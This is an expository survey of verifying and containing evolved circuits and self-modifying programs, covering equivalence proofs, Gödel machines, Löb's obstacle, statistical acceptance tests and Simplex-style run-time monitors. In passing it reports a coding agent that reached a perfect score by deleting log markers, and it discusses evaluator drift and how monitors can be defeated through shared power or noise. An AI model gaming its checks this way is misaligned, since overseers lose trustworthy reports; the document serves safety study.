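| apex1 | 45 | 1,408 | 990 | 30% |
| apex2 | 39 | 235 | 98 | 58% |
| apex3 | 54 | 1,407 | 1,167 | 17% |
| cps | 24 | 1,128 | 698 | 38% |
| ex4p | 128 | 500 | 394 | 21% |

The savings average about 33% across all eleven circuits, somewhat less than the 37.8% in the paper's abstract. The average run did almost as well as the best one. Sekanina's *Evolutionary hardware design* gives an average reduction of 25% in a later comparison that included three commercial design tools. Conventional tools are far faster, though, so the method suits mass-produced circuits.

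Mutating a gate can affect only the outputs it leads to, so Vasicek and Sekanina omitted the other outputs from the miter. Together with a simpler treatment of NOT gates, this made the checks two to three times faster on most circuits. They also found that changing more integers at once shortened each check, because badly damaged circuits are easy to refute, but the search ended with larger circuits.

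The method can only improve a circuit that already computes the right function, so it cannot find one for a task that nobody has yet solved or specified.

### Circuits with a proved maximum error

Some applications tolerate small errors. Neural networks, for instance, perform huge numbers of multiplications and usually give the same answer if the products are slightly off, so an approximate multiplier can save space and power. An equivalence check would reject every such circuit, and engineers prove a bound on its worst error instead. Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, define this as

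worst-case error = largest value, over all inputs, of |exact output − approximate output| / (2^m − 1)

where m is the number of output bits. The miter now contains a subtractor and a comparator in place of the XOR gates, and the solver looks for an input on which the error exceeds the limit.

One experiment started from a 16-bit multiplier with 1,525 gates. After six hours, the median run had reduced it to 54% of its original size with an allowed error of 0.01%, to 33% with 0.1%, and to 16% with 1%. The error limits are percentages of the largest possible output. For a 16-bit multiplier, 0.1% of that is about 4.3 million, so the circuit's answer to 3 × 5 would be allowed to be off by millions. A designer who needs small products to be accurate has to write a stricter condition.

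The solver could take less than a second on one multiplier and several minutes on a similar one, and the offspring of a circuit that was slow to verify tended to be slow to verify too. Češka and colleagues therefore stopped the solver after a set amount of effort and gave unresolved candidates the worst score. With an allowed error of 0.1%, one hour of search reduced the median multiplier to 86% of its original size under a loose limit, and to 37% under a limit ten times tighter. The looser limit worked better for dividers, so they also developed a version that adjusts the limit during the run. In all versions, selection favours circuits that are easy to verify, which is another built-in tendency, but one that the experimenters wanted.

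Rejecting every candidate that the solver can't check in time can discard most of a search's valid designs, as Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *CircuitsDNA*. They evolved multipliers with four accuracy settings in a single circuit, each with its own error limit, and used one miter to check all four. When the solver ran out of time, they sent the candidate to other processors that tested every input. With short time limits on 8-bit circuits, fewer than 1% of checks needed this exhaustive testing, yet those candidates made up 81–87% of all that passed. But exhaustive testing is practical only for small circuits. At a billion tests per second, testing all 4.3 billion combinations of two 16-bit numbers would take about four seconds, while testing all combinations of two 32-bit numbers would take nearly 600 years.

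Qi and colleagues' most efficient multiplier took up 27% less area than an exact one. On a real neural network's workload, with errors of up to 12% allowed, its area multiplied by its power was 56% lower. The proof covers individual products and gives no bound on the network's mistakes, so the researchers had to measure those. With a 1% error limit and some retraining, the image classifier ResNet-20 scored 92.8%, compared with 92.98% using exact arithmetic.

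Proof also makes it safe to take suggestions from an unreliable source. Galeta and Sekanina (2026), in *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design*, trained a neural network on 39,699 approximate multipliers and used it to propose mutations. Some of the resulting 8-bit circuits beat the best in a highly optimised public library. The network's suggestions did not have to be reliable, because the search tested accepted circuits on all 65,536 input pairs. The search also required exact answers whenever either input was zero, which neural networks need and an error limit alone does not guarantee.

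A solver can determine whether a circuit's error ever exceeds a limit, but calculating the average error requires counting errors across all inputs. *Arbitrary Precision Printed Ternary Neural Networks with Holistic Evolutionary Approximation* (2025) uses binary decision diagrams for evolved circuits that count the 1s in a long input. These diagrams can represent a whole truth table compactly. According to *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026), designers of larger circuits sometimes only estimate the error. An estimate from sampled inputs may be accurate, but it guarantees nothing about the inputs left out.

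### AlphaEvolve and Google's AI chips

Evolved changes have now reached commercial processors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name in which language models propose changes to code, automated tests score them, and the better programs become the basis for further changes. In one case, the system modified an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. It rewrote the circuit's description in Verilog, a standard hardware description language, and removed some unnecessary bits, although engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily.

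Google DeepMind said that such a proposal "must pass robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. It also said that an upcoming TPU would include the change, which TPU designers had validated. The company did not name the verification methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they amounted to a full equivalence proof. Such a proof is often possible for this kind of change because the original circuit can serve as the reference. The saving was modest, and conventional software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

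A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the silicon. The company again gave no details of how it checked the circuit, and did not say whether this was the circuit from 2025. A counterintuitive design need not be riskier than a familiar one if an equivalence proof covers it, because the solver does not rely on the designer's intuition. Without such a proof, engineers would have more reason to worry about an error they would not think to test for.

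AlphaEvolve does not itself guarantee correctness, because the user supplies the evaluator that scores each change. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, a programmer provides the evaluator for code that computes on encrypted data. An evaluator that tries only some inputs can miss a rare error. Google Cloud invites businesses to apply AlphaEvolve to their own data and algorithms, and how far each customer can trust the results will depend on its evaluator.

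### What an equivalence proof covers

An equivalence proof shows that two logic diagrams give the same outputs for every input. Engineers need several further assumptions to conclude that a physical chip will do its job.

Proving that an evolved circuit computes the right function requires assuming that each gate on the chip behaves like the gate in the diagram. A manufacturing defect, a low supply voltage or interference from a neighbouring wire can make that assumption false. For circuits that obey the usual design rules, the manufacturer's guarantees make the assumption reasonable within stated limits.

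The reference also has to be right, because a circuit proved equivalent to it will contain any mistake it contains. For some tasks, nobody can write a complete reference. Sekanina describes evolved filters that remove noise from photographs. Researchers score these filters on a training image and then test them on others. They could prove that a filter matches its diagram, but they have no definition of the correct result for every possible photograph.

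A truth table gives the values on which the gates finally settle, but real outputs may flicker first, so designers use a separate timing analysis to show that signals settle before the next clock tick. Circuits with memory need an extension of the proof. If the two circuits have matching memory cells, the checker can treat each stored bit as an extra input and its next value as an extra output. If all the outputs agree and both circuits start in the same state, they will agree after one tick, therefore after two, and so on. Without matching cells, engineers first have to work out how the states of one circuit correspond to those of the other.

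### Why the tone detector could not have passed

Thompson's original detector fails these conditions. At any instant its single input is either high or low, whichever tone is playing. A truth table for it would have two rows, and neither would show how long the input had been high. No circuit that responds only to its current input could tell the tones apart, so no such circuit can serve as a correct reference for the detector.

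A proof about the detector's behaviour over time would have needed an accurate model of its free-running loops. Thompson and Layzell's simulation never worked as a detector, so a valid proof based on a model like it would probably have led to the false conclusion that the real circuit did not work.

The circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its parent, which did not respond. An equivalence checker would therefore have reported no difference between the two.

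The detector that the two researchers later evolved on four chips is a far better candidate for proof, since a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour. Engineers would still have to model its clock and delays and deal with the one cell that had a timing risk. They would also have to specify what counts as a correct output in the first few cycles after the tone changes, before the circuit has responded.

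## Checking each change before a program adopts it

An equivalence proof suits a circuit that should compute the same function with fewer gates. A program that rewrites itself is usually trying to behave differently, so an equivalence checker would reject its most useful changes along with the harmful ones. Researchers have proposed several other requirements, listed here from strictest to loosest:

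| Requirement | What a change needs before the program adopts it |
|---|---|
| Proof of benefit | A proof that adopting it serves the goal better than carrying on without it |
| Proof of an invariant | A proof that a named property still holds |
| Statistical certificate | Fresh test results that a useless change would rarely produce |
| Selection by score | A working program and a benchmark result |

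The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on selection by score.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proofs begin from six groups of axioms, which cover:

- how the hardware's state changes from one step to the next
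- the rewards and costs of what the machine does
- whatever its designers know about the environment
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling
- the program's own starting code
- the goal, as a formula for utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

The searcher runs many short programs that try to write proofs. They can add axioms, apply rules of logic to earlier lines and record facts about the machine's current state, but they cannot insert a line that does not follow. They are looking for a theorem of this form:

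expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the current code

Keeping the current code means continuing the search, so the value of keeping it includes everything the search might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that the new code is better than both the old code and waiting for an alternative. The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher, because the proof already covers later rewrites.

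Some of these theorems would be easy to prove. For example, the machine can prove that doubling the speed of a routine in the searcher is worth the moment it takes to install, without calculating either utility.

Most of these proofs would be very hard to find. The searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs, giving longer programs a smaller share. If the language has 16 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10^24 of the time. If that program needs a millionth of a second on its own, the search would take roughly 38 billion years to finish running it. Schmidhuber expects early rewrites to speed up the search, but the machine has to find those first. A language model that suggests proofs could make the search much shorter.

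To prove that a new editing tool helps a coding agent, someone would still have to supply axioms that formally describe the language model's billions of weights and the tasks people will set. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify this as the practical difficulty in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Axioms can express uncertainty, but it is difficult to obtain a usable model and proof for a complex learning system.

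Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and adds that people could not do much about such cases either. That seems too pessimistic, because the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench without proving that its changes would help.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A further problem arises when the change creates a new version that will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles, and found that the most straightforward formal version fails. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple example with an assistant:

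1. A machine may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A from its axioms, S.
2. It builds an assistant that also reasons from S, and the assistant reports a proof of A.
3. The machine now knows that A is provable from S. To act, it needs A itself, so it needs the rule "whatever S proves is true".
4. Applied to the false sentence 0 = 1, this rule implies that S never proves 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent.
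5. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot derive the rule.
6. Löb's theorem goes further. S can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. A system that vouched for all its own theorems would therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones.

The machine can still get the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, but it cannot check a successor's proofs in advance, because they will concern situations that have not yet arisen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *New report* (2015) that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because it cannot predict the successor's actions in detail.

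*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes this problem for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action, and an unreliable component suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if there is a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. When the suggestion is to become a new version with the same design and axioms, the natural proof needs the forbidden rule, and the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

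Giving the agent the rule anyway leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's goal is for a button to be pressed eventually, no matter when or by whom. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, and either way the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. The obstacle blocks this reasoning, so any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

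### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest approach uses a series of axiom systems. T0 is a standard system, T1 adds the rule that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same rule about T1, and so on. A program using T7 can approve a successor using T6. After seven such rewrites, the program is using T0, and this argument can't justify another rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares find it more promising to use an endless sequence of systems, each able to prove that the next is reliable, but only for a restricted class of statements. A typical statement in this class is "at every time t, the system has not caused a disaster by time t", which a computation could check for any particular t. This approach permits an unlimited number of rewrites. The restriction is sensible because it excludes statements such as "someone will eventually press the button", which no finite amount of waiting could refute.

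Weaver changes the condition for acting on a sentence. He calls a sentence "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification, and he leaves out the general principle that assertible sentences are true. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the axioms of arithmetic it starts from are sound, it never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. A designer could therefore let a machine act on assertible sentences, although the confidence that this is safe has to come from the designer. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a related approach, using two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

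Another approach is to replace proof with probabilistic reasoning, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to their original beliefs. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided two assumptions hold. The world must respond only to its outward behaviour, not to how it reaches decisions, and its separate choices must not trap it in a policy that is worse overall. Demski and colleagues call one of their theorems unsatisfying because it depends mostly on the second assumption. Probabilistic systems can also still fail, and Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier one fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

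This obstacle matters most for a system that has to approve its successors' reasoning without outside help. If a fixed checker outside the program examines each change separately, the program never has to prove that its own axioms are sound, but the obstacle returns when a change would replace the checker.

### Which goal judges the change

A proof or calculation of benefit also depends on whose goal defines the benefit. Schmidhuber's machine may change its own goal, but only if the new goal is provably better according to the old one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent that could rewrite its goal would leave it alone. The answer depends on how it values the future:

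| How the agent values future events | What it does with a chance to change its goal |
|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| By its current goal, ignoring how the change would alter its later actions | Is indifferent, and may change its goal by accident |
| By its current goal, allowing for how the change would alter its later actions | Keeps its goal |

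Suppose an agent whose goal is to fix bugs could switch to the goal of doing nothing. The altered agent would satisfy its new goal perfectly, but it would fix no bugs, so the future after the switch is worthless by the agent's current goal.

The result assumes an agent that predicts the consequences of its changes well and chooses the best option. It hardly applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selects changes by their benchmark results without needing an agent to weigh them against a lasting goal. Goal preservation is also not always desirable, because an agent would have the same reason to keep a bad goal as a good one. Demski and colleagues think an AI system should also be content to let people modify it, and they treat this as a separate problem of whether the system trusts those people.

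### Proving a few properties

A much less demanding approach is to choose a few invariants and require a proof of only those. Necula and Lee developed this method in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated safety policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. In an early demonstration, an operating system accepted network traffic filters this way and then ran them at full speed with no further safety checks.

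*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this to programs that modify themselves. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a change, and only a small proof checker has to be trustworthy. The paper's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its rule for applying a function to its inputs is ordinary data that a running program can change. The invariant is that every change must be a conservative extension, which may give meaning to new expressions but must not change the results of existing ones.

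One proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3, and this can be proved, so the checker accepts the change. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. The expression (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no valid proof can exist and the checker rejects the change. The acceptance rule can also be changed, but only through another checker one level up.

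This requirement is much easier to meet than Schmidhuber's because neither proof has to show that the change is useful. It would still have stopped some real failures. For example, the coding agent that reached a perfect score by removing markers from its log could not have proved that every tool call still wrote a marker. An invariant that would prevent the loss of safety Shao and colleagues measured is far harder to write, because "refuses harmful requests" describes how a neural network responds to language and has no agreed formal definition.

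### The argument over provably safe systems

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small programs to powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose running such AI only on hardware and software that provably meet requirements set by people. They expect AI to do the difficult work of finding the proofs, which simple checkers can then verify. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task into a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may bound the probability of harm instead of giving a certainty.

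The argument for requiring a proof is that it covers situations nobody thought to test and holds however clever or unreliable the source of the code is. Critics object that a proof depends on its model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about physical reality, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems, such as human bodies, that are too complex to model and measure in enough detail. Fallenstein and Soares, who favour research on proofs, also say that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment.

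Thompson's tone detector is a small example in support of the critics, because it depended on a physical effect that its logic diagram did not show. But the circuit also broke the design rules that let engineers rely on proofs about ordinary digital chips.

Better automatic provers make proofs easier to produce, but they do not make specifications more accurate. It is now feasible to prove that a program never writes to certain files. Proving that it never contributes to an epidemic would require a model of biology and human behaviour that nobody has, and a probability bound calculated from a poor model would be no more reliable than the model.

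### Accepting a change on statistical evidence

When a program can't prove that a change is useful, it can require test results that are unlikely to be due to luck. This is harder when it tests many changes. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, and the program tests 40 useless changes, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues deals with this by setting a total error budget, δ, for the program's whole history. Attempt number k may use only part of it, for example

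αₖ = δ / (k × (k + 1))

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. If each test's probability of wrongly passing a change stays within its allowance, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, even if the attempts are not independent. But the program must freeze each candidate before collecting fresh evidence, and must count failed and interrupted tests as attempts. Otherwise it could repeat a test until a change passed by chance.

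Evidence becomes more expensive as the allowance shrinks. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of paired tests that is sufficient under a simple method. With a total budget of 5%, and a 90% chance of recognising a real gain of 10 percentage points, it gives:

| Attempt | Error allowed | Paired tests that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | About 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.045% | About 3,700 |
| 80 | 0.0008% | About 4,900 |

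Detecting a gain of 1 point takes a hundred times as many tests as detecting a gain of 10 points. More sensitive methods need fewer tests, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer.

Wu and colleagues tested a program that chose among seven settings for calculating integrals, running it 2,000 times with 40 proposed changes in each run. When eight quick comparisons decided each change, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but testing took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on each change did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the gain came from careful testing in general and not from the budget. In simulations with weaker effects, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to about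 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the program ended up worse off because the budget also made it reject real improvements.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. They trained it further at a lower learning rate to produce a candidate, then compared the candidate with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the current version was right on 954, so the program adopted the candidate. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development. In the new comparisons, only this candidate was right on 401 draws and only the current version was right on 405, so the program kept the current version. When they revised their paper, the researchers stopped counting some earlier results as certified improvements because the published bounds did not support them.

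The guarantee covers only average performance on the chosen measure. A change that raises the average but occasionally causes a disaster can pass, and so can one that makes an agent more willing to write harmful code, if the tests include no requests for such code. The guarantee also holds only if no change can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. If the evidence per attempt has a fixed limit, the program will under broad conditions adopt only a finite number of changes, because the allowances eventually become too small for any result to satisfy.

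An older and looser method adopts changes first and removes them later. The success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s, periodically undoes any self-modification that was not followed by a lasting acceleration in reward. Restoring the old code does not recover the resources used or reverse what the program did in the meantime.

### Keeping the evaluator honest

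An error budget doesn't help if the measure itself drifts, which could happen in the Red Queen Gödel Machine because its evaluators also evolve. If evaluators were chosen for agreeing with earlier evaluators, or for giving high scores to the agents they grade, the agents and evaluators could move together towards standards that nobody else shares. Iacob and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of drift in models trained on their own judgements.

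To guard against this, they score every challenger on fixed examples that people or objective tests have labelled. In some experiments they also reward it for rejecting work that its predecessor had accepted. They compare evaluators using a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible range. An evaluator that gets 9 of 10 examples right has an estimate of about 64%, and one that gets 80 of 100 right has about 73%, so a short lucky run does not win. In a tie, the existing evaluator stays.

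The outside labels give the evaluators a standard that the system cannot influence. Repeated testing is still a problem, because successive challengers are tested on the same validation examples and one may eventually fit the peculiarities of those examples. Iacob and colleagues keep a third set of examples out of the search, which lets them detect such a failure afterwards but not prevent it.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

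In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This is awkward for those that regularly retrain their software. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

The plan describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods and the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

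The tests in a plan need as much care as a statistical certificate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied how to approve changes to medical software, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that work as a forerunner of their own. One problem Feng and colleagues studied is bio-creep, in which small losses add up over many approved changes. If a rule accepts any new version that is at most 1 point worse than the last, ten approvals in a row can lower performance by 10 points without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

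Such a plan suits a manufacturer that knows roughly what changes it will make, such as retraining a scan reader on images from more hospitals. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could not have written one, because nobody knew which tools and working methods its agents would invent. They could have set the tests and the forbidden changes in advance, but they could not have listed the modifications.

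## Monitoring and containing a design that is not understood

Checks made before a change takes effect can miss problems, so engineers can also guard a design while it is in use, even if they don't know how it works. Thompson and Layzell suggested placing an evolved circuit that has a critical job inside a simpler framework, which would detect a failure and reset the circuit to a safe starting state. The framework might be simple enough to verify formally. They added that it becomes easier to build as people learn more about how the circuit can fail.

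For Thompson's tone detector, the framework could be very small. The output should stay steady during a tone, so a few ordinary clocked gates could count its changes and trigger a reset if it flickered. A thermometer could disconnect the detector whenever the chip left the temperature range in which it had worked perfectly. These safeguards don't require anyone to find the slow physical effect that measures the pulses, but they would miss a steady wrong answer. Detecting one would take a second circuit that can tell the tones apart, which would make the evolved circuit unnecessary.

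### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if it can rearrange the items only through a verified routine that cannot add, delete or alter any of them. When the fast program finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the check fails, or if the fast program does not finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead.

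For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while the slow program may need about 500 billion. The combined system always returns a correctly sorted list, so a bad fast program can only waste time. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and points out that the guarantee holds for any sorting component, even a person. It would also hold for an evolved program that nobody could explain.

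### The Simplex architecture

A controller for a moving machine is harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct at a given moment. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of the Simplex architecture, which avoids this problem. It has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out a command, so nobody has to specify the correct one.

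*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such test. The monitor calculates whether the machine would stay within its limits if the complex controller kept control for one more short interval and the simple controller then took over permanently. If it would, the monitor lets the complex controller's command through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

This keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs, provided it starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. The monitor passes a command only if the next state is also of this kind. If a command fails the test, the simple controller can still keep the machine safe from its current state. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical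 Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes. One verified monitor can therefore guard every version of a controller that is still evolving.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to Sha, its normal flight software is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

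Even the backup controller can be a design that nobody has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses checks during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. The system stores the last plan that passed a safety check and follows it if the backup fails to produce another that passes. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. An evolved controller could serve as either the main controller or the backup, provided that the engineers have an accurate model of how the machine moves.

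### Twelve metres from an obstacle

Suppose an evolved controller flies a drone at 10 m/s. The drone can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to react. The distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

The monitor must therefore act before an obstacle is closer than 12 metres, whatever the evolved controller is doing. At 11 metres the drone has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that checked only for contact would classify both situations as safe.

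The required distance is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 m |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 44 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 seconds | 15 m |
| Braking of only 4 m/s² | 14.5 m |
| Controller accelerates at 5 m/s² until the brakes respond | 14.2 m |

If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the monitor still acts at 12 metres, the drone hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The last row matters most for a controller that nobody understands, because the 12-metre figure assumes that the drone does not speed up during the reaction time. The engineer must either enforce a speed limit from outside the controller or use the longer distance. A sensor that detects obstacles only within 10 metres also limits the drone's safe speed to about 9 m/s.

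Many craft cannot stop and hover as a drone can. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an aeroplane's backup may instead fly it in a safe circle, and a spacecraft's may move it into a safe orbit.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers use the term run-time assurance for the Simplex architecture and related methods that correct unsafe commands during operation. These methods can also supervise a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

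That system, Auto GCAS, has only one recovery manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the manoeuvre would take and starts it when that path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. With lift doors, preventing collisions should come before avoiding false activations, since reopening the doors unnecessarily does little harm.

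A monitor can also intervene gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. On a modified F-16, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and acceleration in all fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. These are strong results for containing a controller that behaves unpredictably, but the method requires a model of the aircraft, a measurable definition of safety and a known backup manoeuvre.

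ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) treats run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. This approach is meant to make later upgrades to the function easier to approve. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must still meet the level of assurance the safety assessment requires, so verification shifts to these simpler parts.

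A monitor gives less protection if it tends to fail when the controller does. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a million hours. But if both rely on the same camera, fog may cause the dangerous command and also prevent the monitor from detecting it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that engineers combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor because backup copies can likewise share design faults.

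### Keeping the monitor out of reach

*Certified Control* (2021) says that a monitor is a trustworthy safeguard only if its check is sufficient and it is properly isolated from the system it guards. Isolation is harder on an FPGA because configuration bits define every circuit on the chip, including the monitor.

Some FPGAs let engineers rewrite one region while the rest keeps running, so they can put the monitor in one region and the evolving circuit in another. The search sends its bits to the configuration memory only through a fixed loader, which sets their addresses, so no genotype can specify a change outside the evolving region. The evolving circuit has no connection to the port that writes the configuration, and its output reaches the machine only through a gate that the monitor controls. Engineers also have to keep the genotype from controlling any wire the monitor uses, including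 wires that cross the evolving region.

This protects the monitor's configuration but does not isolate it physically, because both regions share a power supply and a piece of silicon. The grey cells in Thompson's detector affected their neighbours without using a signal wire, and a soldering iron on a nearby bench affected some of Layzell's oscillators through the power supply. If many evolving cells switch at once, the supply voltage may dip and slow the monitor down. Suppose the monitor's slowest calculation takes 8 nanoseconds and its clock ticks every 10. If its gates take 30% longer to switch, the calculation takes 10.4 nanoseconds and the monitor may store the wrong result.

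The monitor can also interfere with the evolving circuit. Its switching creates electrical noise, and selection could favour a circuit that uses this noise. If engineers later replaced the monitor with a better one, the evolved circuit might stop working.

A separate chip with its own power supply avoids most of these problems. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the trusted controller and the monitor on a dedicated FPGA, away from the processor that runs the complex controller. The monitor must also keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* explains that the original Simplex guarantee fails if the monitor or the trusted controller misses a cycle. One precaution is to disconnect the evolved circuit automatically unless the monitor keeps sending a regular signal.

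A second chip adds weight and uses power, which may be a problem for small robots. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, therefore put the trusted and untrusted sides on one chip, under a hypervisor, a small program that controls which parts of the hardware each side can use. The untrusted side ran a neural network, while the trusted side handled the sensors, the motors and the monitor. The hypervisor reserved memory capacity for each side so that a busy neural network would not delay the monitor. The arrangement worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. It deals with competition for memory and processor time, but the two sides still share a power supply.

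### Containing a program that edits itself

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. The agents could not modify the host computer, had limited network access, and ran under strict time limits. The researchers did not use any of the agents for real software development.

The researchers also monitored the agents' performance and code changes. The archive recorded each agent's parent and every code change, so people could trace a fault to the edit that introduced it, find the descendants that inherited it and return to an earlier version. The run produced about six designs a day, few enough for a person to read every change, but even a careful reader might approve an edit like the one that removed the log markers, because it looked like tidying. A much faster system would need automatic screening.

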